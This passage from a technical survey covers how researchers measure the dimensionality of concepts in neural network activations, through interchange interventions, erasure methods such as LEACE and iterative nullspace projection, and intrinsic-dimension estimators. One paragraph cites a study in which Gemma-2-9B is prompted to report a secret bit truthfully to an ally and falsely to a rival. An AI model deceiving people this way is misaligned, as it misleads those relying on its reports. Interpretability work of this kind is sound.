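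In a reply published in 2024, researchers who had developed DAS argued that the test can reject good explanations, because even intuitive and desirable ones can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its subspaces. The removal test is therefore better treated as a warning than as proof that a subspace is wrong.

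Applying DAS to an untrained network measures how much accuracy the search can achieve by itself. Geiger and colleagues tested this on the matching task, using networks that take 16 input values and guess at random. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the interchange accuracy. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, accuracy rose because the search had many random mechanisms to choose from. A larger k also gives the search more freedom, so a researcher should repeat this control at each k in the sweep and count only the difference in accuracy between the trained and untrained networks.

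Two other controls address overfitting more generally. Huang and colleagues train on some entities and test on others, so a subspace that works only for the training cities scores poorly. Wu and colleagues also trained Boundless DAS on the token before the first digit of the price, where the search shouldn't find anything because the model hasn't yet seen the price.

### Swaps that create activations the model never produces

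Another objection is that common interventions often move activations away from those the network naturally produces, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They distinguish harmless shifts, which don't affect behaviour, from harmful ones, which trigger behaviour the network wouldn't normally show. In the harmful cases, the researcher sees how the network handles unusual activations, which may differ from how it handles the concept.

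A swap gives the subspace values that it takes for some real input, which Huang and colleagues cite as an advantage over interventions that insert arbitrary numbers. However, the swap combines those values with the rest of the activation from another input, and that combination may never occur for a real input.

If k is too small, a swap can produce an activation unlike any the concept normally has. For example, if weekdays lie on a circle, Monday is at (1.00, 0.00) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Wednesday's gives (−0.22, 0.00), which is almost as far from the nearest day as neighbouring days are from each other, so it doesn't clearly represent any day. Replacing both coordinates gives exactly Wednesday. If interchange accuracy rises between k = 1 and k = 2, the low score at k = 1 may partly come from the strange activation, but here it still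 correctly indicates that the concept needs both dimensions.

A researcher can test whether swapped activations are unnatural by measuring their distance to the nearest natural ones and comparing it with the usual distance between natural activations. This distance can change with k, so the check is needed at every point on the curve. Swapping between the two members of a contrast pair can reduce the problem, because the remainder from the base is then compatible with the part from the source. Grant and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. For steering, the fluency score is a partial check, since text often becomes incoherent when activations move too far from their usual range, but an unnatural activation can still produce fluent text.

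### What a saturation curve leaves open

The saturation rank can be too high or too low even when the score is reliable. It's too high if the search fails to find a small subspace that exists. Wu and colleagues reported the best of three runs because gradient descent can get stuck, and a poor score at small k may mean only that all the runs got stuck. The rank is too low if a few directions, acting through a normally inactive pathway, can replace the larger set that the network normally uses. As with probes, other subspaces at the same layer might work just as well.

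The curve also doesn't show what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT has a single variable for whether one word implies another, and interchange accuracy at layer 9 was 1.00 at k = 64, 128 and 256. They then learned a second rotation inside the subspace, which split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. Swapping the subspace had changed the words, and BERT worked out the relation from them. The same test on the matching networks scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, so those networks did store whether two objects matched rather than which objects they were. The sweep gave high scores in both cases, but in BERT it measured the number of dimensions for a pair of words, not for the relation between them.

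## Loss of information and behaviour as dimensions are deleted

Ablation deletes a concept from a network's activations, whereas swapping and steering change it. To measure a concept's rank by ablation, researchers delete more and more directions until a probe or the network stops working, and take the number deleted at that point as the rank. They use "ablation saturation" for two different measurements. In one, they delete the subspace from stored activations and track how far a probe's accuracy falls. In the other, they delete it while the network runs and track how far the network's performance on its own task falls. Probe accuracy can collapse while task performance hardly changes, and the reverse can also happen.

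Deletion takes two forms. The simple form replaces h with h − UUᵀh, which sets the coordinates inside the subspace to zero. The mean-preserving form, h − UUᵀ(h − μ), sets them to their average over the data. This usually disturbs the network less, because zero may be far from any value the network produces.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher trains a frozen probe once, on intact activations, and then tests it on activations without the subspace to measure how much that classifier relied on the deleted directions. They train a refitted probe from scratch on activations without the subspace to test whether any linear classifier can still detect the concept.

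*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the difference with two coordinates. Suppose a network writes a binary value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The frozen probe now gets the same input every time, so its accuracy falls to chance, while a refitted probe reads y from the second coordinate with no loss. The network's task performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first coordinate, but doesn't change if it reads the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because y was available throughout.

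A frozen probe is still the right choice for some questions, such as how strongly a fixed readout of one quantity relies on the subspace for another. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) measures this with frozen classifiers and mean-preserving deletion.

### Why K − 1 directions are enough

The centred averages of K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions, and *LEACE* proved that deleting these removes everything a linear classifier could use. The proof applies to convex losses, such as cross-entropy. A linear classifier gives each activation a score, and with a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. After the deletion, all classes have the same average activation and therefore the same average score, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

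In Jiang's example, with y equal to 1 or −1, the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Deleting the single direction (1, 1)/√2 leaves (0, 0) for every input, which removes both copies of y. Deleting one direction would also be enough if the network had copied y into 100 coordinates. Successfully erasing a binary concept by deleting one direction therefore doesn't show that the concept is one-dimensional, because the rank of the erasure follows from the number of labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE deletes nothing (rank 0) when the activations and the label have zero covariance, although a nonlinear classifier may still tell the two groups apart.

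Many deletions make the class averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For a binary concept, it moves each activation along the difference in means, by an amount calculated with the best linear predictor of the concept. In the earlier example of correlated noise, the class averages differ by 1 along the first coordinate, and the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.8. An ordinary projection would set the first coordinate to zero, whereas LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the part of the first that is unrelated to the class.

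The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the averages. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) tested this in a 1,024-dimensional space, with a concept that could be erased completely by deleting one known direction. When the researchers estimated that direction from 100 examples and deleted it, a probe on independent data still reached an AUROC of 0.881. The AUROC fell to 0.754 with 1,000 examples and 0.572 with 8,000, which is still above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If a probe succeeds after a rank-1 deletion, the concept may therefore have a second dimension, or the deleted direction may have been estimated inaccurately.

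The guarantee also depends on the metric. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even when two classes have equal averages, a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, which measures how often the score correctly ranks a pair of examples, one from each class. For example, suppose two thirds of one class are at −1 and one third at 2, and the other class is always at 0. Both classes average 0, but the first class ranks lower in two thirds of pairs. A researcher who reports AUROC after a perfect linear erasure may therefore find some signal left.

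### Counting by iterative removal

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020, and researchers often use it to count dimensions. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Delete the direction, or directions, that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until the new probe does no better than chance or the number of deletions reaches a set budget.

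Repeatedly fitting a probe and deleting its direction usually removes far more than K − 1 directions, because a probe's direction is generally not the difference in means. In the correlated-noise example, the best probe uses the direction (1, −0.8) and is right 80% of the time. After this direction is deleted, the class averages are still 0.62 apart along the remaining direction, and a refitted probe is right 59% of the time. The method therefore deletes both dimensions, whereas deleting only the difference in means removes all the linear information.

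The count also depends on the coordinates. If the researcher first rescaled the activations so that the noise had the same strength in every direction, the best probe would point along the difference in means, and one step would be enough. Rescaling of this kind doesn't change what a linear classifier can read, so a count that changes with it is not a property of the concept. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* makes this claim in its title.

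*LEACE* compared the two approaches on 18 parts of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds of iterative removal deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag. The LEACE method deleted 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT relies on parts of speech, because iterative removal harmed its word predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE harmed them most at layer 11. Published estimates of the number of dimensions for refusal, in which a language model declines a request, range from one to several, according to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*.

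Features that correlate with a concept can also inflate its dimension count. Guerner and colleagues give an example in which a model uses "go" only in the singular ("goes") and "walk" only in the plural. The choice of verb then determines its grammatical number, so deleting the number direction leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number in the rest of the activation. To remove that information, the researcher would have to delete the verb's identity as well. To avoid this, Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by combining the concept part of one activation with the rest of another, and then measure the information.

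### Deleting what small networks compute

Jiang tested probe deletion on three tasks in which a network must update a running answer after each token. In Parity, the answer is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S₃, each token rearranges three items in one of two ways, and the answer is the current arrangement, out of six possible. In Dyck-2, the tokens are two kinds of brackets, and the answer is the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

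The networks were a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and four networks that carry a running state from token to token: Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU. Each had four layers of 128 dimensions. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations of task and network four times, with different random seeds.

Deleting the probe's direction removed almost no information. A refitted probe stayed within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. For example, accuracy stayed at 1.000 in the transformer on Dyck-2 and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in Mamba on Parity. Probes also recovered their accuracy after Jiang deleted all K − 1 directions that the original probe used. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those directions need not span the differences between class averages.

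To measure the effect on the network, Jiang used the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost to the deletion divided by the network's original margin over guessing. A drop of 100% means the network is reduced to guessing. On Parity and S₃, the relative drop from deleting one direction was between 0 and 4.9%, which would usually count as evidence that the networks don't use the variable. An appendix gives larger single-direction drops on Parity, about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which conflicts with the 4.9% maximum. The refitting result doesn't depend on which figures are right.

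Jiang then used iterative removal with a limit of 100 directions and deleted the resulting subspace while the network ran. As a control, Jiang deleted random subspaces of the same size. The following table gives averages over the four seeds. In each pair of drops, the first is for the probe's subspace and the second is for the random one.

| Task | Network | Directions deleted | Refitted probe accuracy | Drop at 32 directions | Drop at full deletion |
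|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.00 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 0.02 |
| S₃ | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.04 |
| S₃ | Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.01 |
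| S₃ | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.73 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.02 |
| S₃ | LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.00 |
| S₃ | GRU | 100 | 0.35 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.03 |
| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.93 / 0.59 |
| Dyck-2 | Mamba | 100 | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.31 |
| Dyck-2 | Mamba-2 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.67 / 0.01 | 0.85 / 0.35 |
| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 100 | 0.42 | 0.57 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.63 |
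| Dyck-2 | GRU | 100 | 0.38 | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.64 |

On Parity and S₃, the deletion lowered relative accuracy by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces. Jiang concluded that the networks do depend on the information the probes detect, and that the near-zero drops came from the single-direction method.

Parity is a binary concept, so if the class averages differ, deleting a single direction is enough to remove the linear information about it. The 66 to 100 directions are therefore not the number of dimensions of parity. Iterative removal also deletes most of a 128-dimensional layer, and in many cases it reached its budget before the probe fell to chance. In the LSTM on Parity, the network had lost 97% of its relative accuracy while a refitted probe was still right 86% of the time. That drop shows that the network depends on the deleted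 directions, but not what happens when parity is missing, since the information about parity was still there.

One run of Mamba on Parity gave the opposite result. Iterative removal brought a refitted probe down to chance (0.514) after only 23 directions, but deleting them did not hurt the network's performance. Jiang made the deletion after the last of the four layers, so the few remaining steps that turn the activation into an answer must have used information that a linear probe misses. The normalisation step before the output may explain this, because it is nonlinear and could turn a difference in spread into a difference in averages. This was one run out of 60, and the drop in performance varied widely across the four Mamba runs on Parity, with a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.40.

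Jiang also tested two language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after further training on the tasks. Their layers have 768 dimensions, and Jiang raised the limit on deleted dimensions to 256. On Parity, the deletion lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, while deleting random subspaces lowered it by less than 0.03. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within the limit, so Jiang treats these drops as lower bounds on the effect of a complete erasure.

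The choice of layer also affects the result. On Dyck-2, the probes in all the small networks reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at several layers, so the layer picked as best changed with the seed. In Mamba, deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.12 to 0.14 at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. Jiang therefore uses the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the best accuracy.

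### Random subspaces as a control

Deleting enough directions damages any network, whatever those directions encode. The random-subspace control measures this general damage by deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions. On Dyck-2, deleting 100 random directions lowers relative accuracy by 0.31 to 0.64, so the drops at full deletion overstate the effect of the probe's subspace. They are also hard to compare across networks that have lost different numbers of directions. Jiang therefore also compares all networks with 32 directions deleted from each. Deleting 32 random directions lowers relative accuracy by less than 0.04 in the transformer and the two Mamba networks, but by 0.14 in the GRU and 0.28 in the LSTM, so the evidence for the GRU and LSTM is weaker.

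Deleting a concept's directions sometimes does no more damage than deleting random ones. In Mamba-130M on Parity, this was true of the probe's direction at 22 of the 24 layers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found the same problem with iterative removal. In two of three cases, random projections harmed the model's main task more than iterative removal did, so the damage from iterative removal was not evidence that the model relied on the concept. LEACE and mean projection, which deletes the difference in means, did not have this problem.

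A random subspace of the same rank is a lenient control, however. If a researcher deletes k of d dimensions at random, a direction loses on average a share k/d of its squared length, so deleting 96 of 128 dimensions leaves each direction about half its original length. Parity needs only the sign of a strong signal, which survives this shrinking, whereas Dyck-2 requires the network to tell 11 depths apart. This probably explains why deleting random subspaces reduces performance so little on Parity and so much on Dyck-2. A stricter control matches the variance as well as the rank. For single directions, Jiang also drew random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's, and deleting them reduced performance by at most 0.004.

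The control can also help locate where a curve levels off. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) deleted subspaces that encode four kinds of basic movement from OpenVLA, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. The few-shot success rate was 0.46 after deleting the smallest subspace, 0.30 after deleting four dimensions and 0.27 after deleting the largest. With random subspaces, it fell from 0.61 to 0.57. The effect of the movement subspace therefore levelled off at about four dimensions, while the general damage stayed small. The deletion was also fairly specific, since success on tasks like those in the training data fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. But the researchers also used four movement labels to train the probe, which may have influenced the result.

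Two deletions of the same concept can do very different amounts of damage even when they have equal rank. *LEACE* deleted parts of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte of text, both without any deletion and after deleting random subspaces of the same rank. It rose to 1.73 with the LEACE method and 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal projection that deletes equally many directions but ignores correlations between features. Predicting each token from its frequency alone gives a loss of 2.90, so the orthogonal projection must have destroyed much more than parts of speech.

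### Eleven languages and 100 deleted directions

*Beyond Accuracy* tested language subspaces in four language models with frozen and refitted probes. The researchers built the subspaces from 7,500 mathematics problems in 11 languages, using two methods. One took the span of the differences between the languages' average activations, which has at most ten dimensions. The other, DiffPCA, subtracted each problem's average activation over the 11 translations from the activation for each translation, rescaled the results to length one and applied PCA, so its subspace could have more than ten dimensions. The researchers then deleted each subspace from activations for 250 other problems in the same languages and trained probes to identify the language.

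Deleting the ten-dimensional span of the language averages cut the accuracy of frozen probes to 24–36% in three models, where guessing gives about 9%. In the fourth, R1-Distill, frozen accuracy was still 94.6%. Refitted probes stayed close to perfect in every model and at every rank, layer and deletion strength tested. Deleting random subspaces left frozen probes at 100%. But deleting the leading principal components of all activations, computed without language labels, also cut frozen accuracy to 19–36% in the same three models, so a large drop in frozen accuracy is not specific to language directions.

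By the K − 1 theorem, ten directions are enough for 11 languages, but this guarantee covers only the 7,500 problems used to estimate the directions. The refitted probes succeeded on 250 other problems, so the languages' averages there must still have differed after the deletion. In Qwen2.5-7B, raising the rank of a DiffPCA subspace from 10 to 100 increased its share of the spread between translations from 48% to 74%, but the refitted probes still identified the language almost perfectly.

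The researchers also edited language subspaces while Qwen2.5 read the problems, before it wrote its answers. In the reference setting, they weakened the part of the activation inside the subspace by 30% in layers 10 to 19 and strengthened it by 30% in layers 20 to 27, instead of deleting it. A weaker version of this edit on ten dimensions raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. The reference edit on a single dimension raised this joint score slightly, to 64.2%. The best setting therefore depends on which behaviour is scored. The researchers chose and tested the single-dimension setting on the same problems, so the small gain needs confirmation on new ones.

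### Why the curves need not fall steadily

In R1-Distill, the frozen probe scored 0.925 after the researchers deleted ten DiffPCA directions and 0.995 after they deleted 100. A frozen probe can recover like this because its weights can make noise in one direction cancel noise in another. Suppose y and n are independent, each 1 or −1, and the activation is (y/2 + n, n, y/2). A probe that takes the first coordinate minus the second plus the third gets exactly y, because n cancels. Deleting the first coordinate changes the score to y/2 − n, whose sign depends only on n, so the probe is right half the time. Deleting the second coordinate as well leaves y/2, so the probe is always right again.

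The form of the deletion can produce the same pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* uses the simple form, which also removes the average activation inside the subspace. This adds a constant to each language's score, and the constants may favour the wrong language at one rank and nearly cancel at another. Either effect could explain the recovery in R1-Distill. A saturation rank from a frozen probe therefore depends on which ranks the researcher tested.

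With unlimited data, a refitted probe can't improve as the researcher deletes further directions on top of earlier ones, because any classifier that works on the smaller remainder would also have been available before. In practice, it can. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave the language model Gemma-2-9B a secret bit in its prompt, which it was to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He then removed the bit from its activations by iterative removal and refitted the probe. Its AUROC, counting reversed rankings as equally informative, was as follows:

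| Directions deleted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.913 | 0.997 |
| Layer 32 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.591 | 0.608 |

At both layers, the bit was easier to read after eight deletions than after four. Jayabahu fitted these control probes on only 420 examples with 3,584 dimensions each, so chance plays a large part, and deleting strong unrelated variation can also make a weak signal easier to find. After two deletions at layer 32, the AUROC was 0.727 when he estimated the directions from fewer examples than dimensions, and 0.600 when he used 4,000 examples.

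Gemma's answers to the ally hardly changed, and at least 99.8% of them were truthful after every deletion. But the bit was never completely gone. After every deletion, the refitted probe still scored above the level that Jayabahu measured with shuffled labels, which was about 0.58 at layer 32. The stable answers therefore don't show that the model doesn't use the bit, and Jayabahu drew no conclusion about whether it does.

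Other sweeps are more regular. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports that the concept gets steadily harder to recover as its method deletes more dimensions. Kiepura and colleagues removed language information from the embeddings of SwiLTra, a collection of documents in three languages, by deleting PCA directions that they found without labels. A linear probe for language had an AUROC of 0.906 after they deleted one direction and 0.634 after they deleted two, which is K − 1 for three languages. The second deletion also raised the share of matching documents found in the top ten search results from 0.897 to 0.968. Deleting many more directions removed little more language information and made the search worse.

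On a second collection, SCOTUS, higher ranks reduced the leakage but never brought it close to the level LEACE reached with labels. Kiepura and colleagues point out that a rank sweep alone doesn't show whether such a gap comes from too few directions or badly chosen ones. Comparing the sweep with a labelled deletion of K − 1 directions on the same data can help separate the two, because a large gap at a higher rank suggests that the directions were badly chosen.

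## Estimators of intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on a shape that may be curved, whereas explained variance, probes, swaps and deletions are used to count the dimensions of a flat subspace. Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, without labels, a probe or an intervention.

These distances can be used to estimate intrinsic dimension because the number of neighbours grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. If points are scattered along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a flat sheet, it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions, it multiplies the number by 2^d. Here d is the intrinsic dimension, not the length of the activation vector. The same holds for a curved line or sheet if the neighbourhood is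 small enough to be nearly flat.

### The ratio of two distances

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced the TwoNN estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). It needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is always at least 1.

Suppose the points around a chosen point are scattered at random with equal density in d dimensions, and r₂ is known. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A smaller ball of radius r₂/t has a share 1/t^d of the volume, so the nearest neighbour lies inside it with probability t^(−d). In that case, μ is greater than t, which gives:

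P(μ > t) = t^(−d), for t ≥ 1

The ratio μ follows a Pareto law that doesn't depend on the density of points, so crowded and sparse regions can contribute to the same estimate. In one dimension, μ is greater than 2 for half the points, but in ten dimensions it is greater than 2 for only about one point in a thousand, so ratios close to 1 indicate many dimensions.

To estimate d from n points, a researcher can treat the ratios as independent and choose the d that makes them most likely. The probability density of each ratio is dμ^(−d−1), so the log-likelihood is n log d − (d + 1)Σ log μ. Its derivative, n/d − Σ log μ, is zero when

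d = n / Σ log μ

For five points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0, the calculation is:

| μ | log μ | 1/log μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 10.49 |
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 5.48 |
| 1.3 | 0.262 | 3.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 2.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.693 | 1.44 |
| Sum | 1.639 | 23.70 |

The estimate is 5/1.639, or about 3.05. With only five points, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 6. The formula also overestimates slightly on average. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives an unbiased version with n − 1 in place of n, which yields 2.44 here. With 1,000 points, the correction hardly matters, and the standard error falls to about 3% of the estimate if the ratios are independent. They are not quite independent, because nearby points often share neighbours.

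Facco and colleagues use the same law but fit a line. They plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, where F is the share of points with a ratio no larger than μ, and estimate d as the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they got 2.01. A few extreme ratios can ruin the fit, so they recommend discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios. On a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, this changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

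### Larger neighbourhoods

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published an estimator in 2004 that uses the k nearest neighbours of each point. If T_i is the distance from point x to its i-th neighbour, the estimate at x is:

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ log(T_k/T_i) ]^(−1), with the sum over i = 1 to k − 1

For a point whose four nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, the three logarithms are 0.693, 0.511 and 0.288. Their mean is 0.497, so the estimate is 2.01.

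Each point gets its own estimate, and a researcher has to combine them. Levina and Bickel took the plain average. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2005 to average the inverses and then invert the result. For k = 2, the local estimate is 1/log μ, which is the last column of the table. The plain average of that column is 4.74, while MacKay and Ghahramani's method gives 3.05, the same as TwoNN. The plain average is higher because a single point whose two nearest neighbours are almost equally distant can have a very large local estimate.

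A larger k uses more data per point and reduces random error, but it requires the density to be constant and the shape nearly flat over a wider region. Denti and colleagues' generalised-ratio estimator, Gride, addresses this trade-off by using the ratio of the distances to two more distant neighbours, usually the n₁-th and the 2n₁-th. Raising n₁ shows how the estimate changes with scale while still using every point.

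Local PCA runs PCA on the neighbours of one point at a time and counts the large eigenvalues, which should correspond to directions in the plane tangent to the cloud at that point. Curvature and noise add smaller eigenvalues, so the researcher needs a cutoff, as with a scree plot. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) lists many such cutoffs and warns that the result can be very sensitive to the choice.

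Estimators based on persistent homology measure how a total length grows with the number of points, n. Persistent homology tracks how points join into connected pieces as the distance allowed between them grows. The simplest of these estimators connect all the points with the shortest possible tree, whose length grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/d) in d dimensions. Doubling the number of points therefore hardly changes the length for a curve, but multiplies it by about 1.41 for a sheet and 1.87 in ten dimensions.

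The assumptions behind each estimator can matter more than the amount of data. *IdEst* (2026) tested several estimators on points spaced evenly along a helix, whose true dimension is 1. As the number of points increased, the tree-based estimate converged to 1, the Levina–Bickel estimate didn't, and TwoNN diverged. Every point except the two at the ends is equally far from its two nearest neighbours, so the ratio of those distances is μ = 1 and log μ = 0. Only the end points contribute to the sum in the TwoNN formula, which gives a dimension of about 144 for 200 points.

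### Noise, scale and sample size

Noise gives a curve or sheet some thickness in every direction. If neighbours are closer together than this thickness, the estimate includes the noise directions too. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral, using one random number to set each point's position along it, and added a little noise to all three coordinates. The true dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99.

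Noise can spread in many more directions in activations than in three coordinates. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) calibrated its estimators on artificial data before applying them to a network, using 500 points on spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of scale 0.05. For a true dimension of 1, TwoNN gave 18.7. If the circle had radius 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate, neighbours along the circle would be about 0.013 apart, but noise alone would separate two copies of the same point by about 0.4. The average error exceeded the 50% limit the researchers had set in advance, so they marked all their estimates of intrinsic dimension as unreliable and drew no conclusions from them.

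This kind of noise makes the estimate rise with the sample size, because more points bring neighbours closer together. Facco and colleagues therefore compute the estimate on random subsets of different sizes and look for a plateau, a range of sizes over which it stays constant. For a flat sheet with weak noise in 20 other directions, the plateau was at 2 for subsets of around 1,000 points, and the estimate rose for larger ones. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the plateau was at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images, and the estimate was higher for the full set. Facco and colleagues consider the plateau more useful than the limit for infinite data, because it counts the "soft" directions, in which the data can move by a significant amount.

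Gride can find the plateau without discarding points. Denti and colleagues tested it on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added in a third direction. The estimate was about 2.85 when the distance to the neighbours was similar to the noise's standard deviation, and it fell to 2.1 at a distance of 0.08.

Having too few points lowers the estimate. The number of points needed to fill a space evenly grows exponentially with its dimension, so estimates for high-dimensional data are usually too low, and researchers often treat them as lower bounds. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) found that the gap between the estimated and true dimension widens drastically as the true dimension increases. Because noise raises an estimate and sparse sampling lowers it, we usually don't know whether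 the estimate for a set of activations is too high or too low.

Binnie and colleagues point out that intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution that produced the data, not of a finite dataset. The points by themselves have dimension 0, and a sufficiently twisted curve, which has dimension 1, can pass through any set of them. Estimating the distribution's dimension requires an assumption about how sharply the underlying shape can bend.

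### Isolating the concept

These estimators don't use labels, so they measure the dimension of all the variation in the sample. Activations for sentences about weekdays, for example, also vary with the topic, the length and the other words. To estimate the dimension of one concept, a researcher has to remove this other variation.

The choice of words in the samples alone can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) cut off 10,000 Wikipedia passages at a chosen word and recorded the activations of the language model Qwen3-8B there. Using Gride with the 64th and 128th neighbours, they found a much higher intrinsic dimension for nouns than for prepositions in nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only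 about 43. When they took 25 words of each kind, matched for frequency and with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

Their explanation is that activations for the same word cluster together even in different contexts. Suppose each word occurs in m passages and the estimator uses the neighbours numbered k/2 and k. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours usually belong to the same word, so the estimate measures how context changes that word's activation. If k/2 is at least m, both belong to other words, and the estimate measures how the vocabulary spreads out. The switch begins when the number of different words is N/k, where N is the total number of passages, which is about 78 words for N = 10,000 and k = 128. In the unmatched comparison, each noun occurred in about four passages and each preposition in about 230, so the researchers were comparing the spread of the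 noun vocabulary with the effect of context on single prepositions.

The switch appeared at the predicted point for all six values of k tested, from 16 to 512. The clusters were less distinct near the output, where the share of a word's neighbours that were the same word fell to 0.2–0.4 for the samples with the most varied vocabulary.

The same reasoning applies to concepts with few values. If a researcher collects 10,000 activations for the seven days of the week, each day has about 1,430. At any of the scales Osman and colleagues used, the neighbours of a Monday would be other Mondays, so the estimate would not reflect how the days are arranged. For both neighbours to come from other days, k would have to be at least about 2,860, and the density of activations is far from uniform across neighbourhoods that large.

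Averaging the activations for each day removes the variation due to context, but it leaves only seven points. On an ideal circle, each day has two equally distant neighbours, so every μ is 1 and the TwoNN formula divides by zero. Prompts that are identical except for the weekday also give only seven activations. Researchers who study curved concepts therefore usually plot the averaged activations and infer the intrinsic dimension from the shape they recognise.

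### Circles for days and months, a helix for character counts

Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes automatically. They used sparse autoencoders to find groups of dictionary directions that form an "irreducible" feature, meaning one that doesn't split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. Besides the weekday circle, they found a circle for the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Both would have a linear dimension of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1 if they were perfect circles.

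Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for modular addition, which here means counting forward through the days or months and starting again at the end. They report that the circles fitted a continuous notion of time, so the arcs between the named days would have a meaning too.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the weekdays are seven discrete states rather than points on a continuous ring. They tested the arcs between days with sentences that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They combined all 21 pairs of days with five levels of confidence, both orders of the two days and 32 ways of continuing the sentence, for 6,720 prompts. For each prompt, they compared the angle of Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the full stop with the angles of the two named days on the fitted ring.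 If the ring is continuous, changing the confidence should move the activation along the arc from one day to the other. If there are only seven states and nothing meaningful between them, the intrinsic dimension of the weekday is 0 rather than 1. The linear dimension is 2 in both cases, so projecting onto the subspace or deleting it doesn't require settling the dispute.

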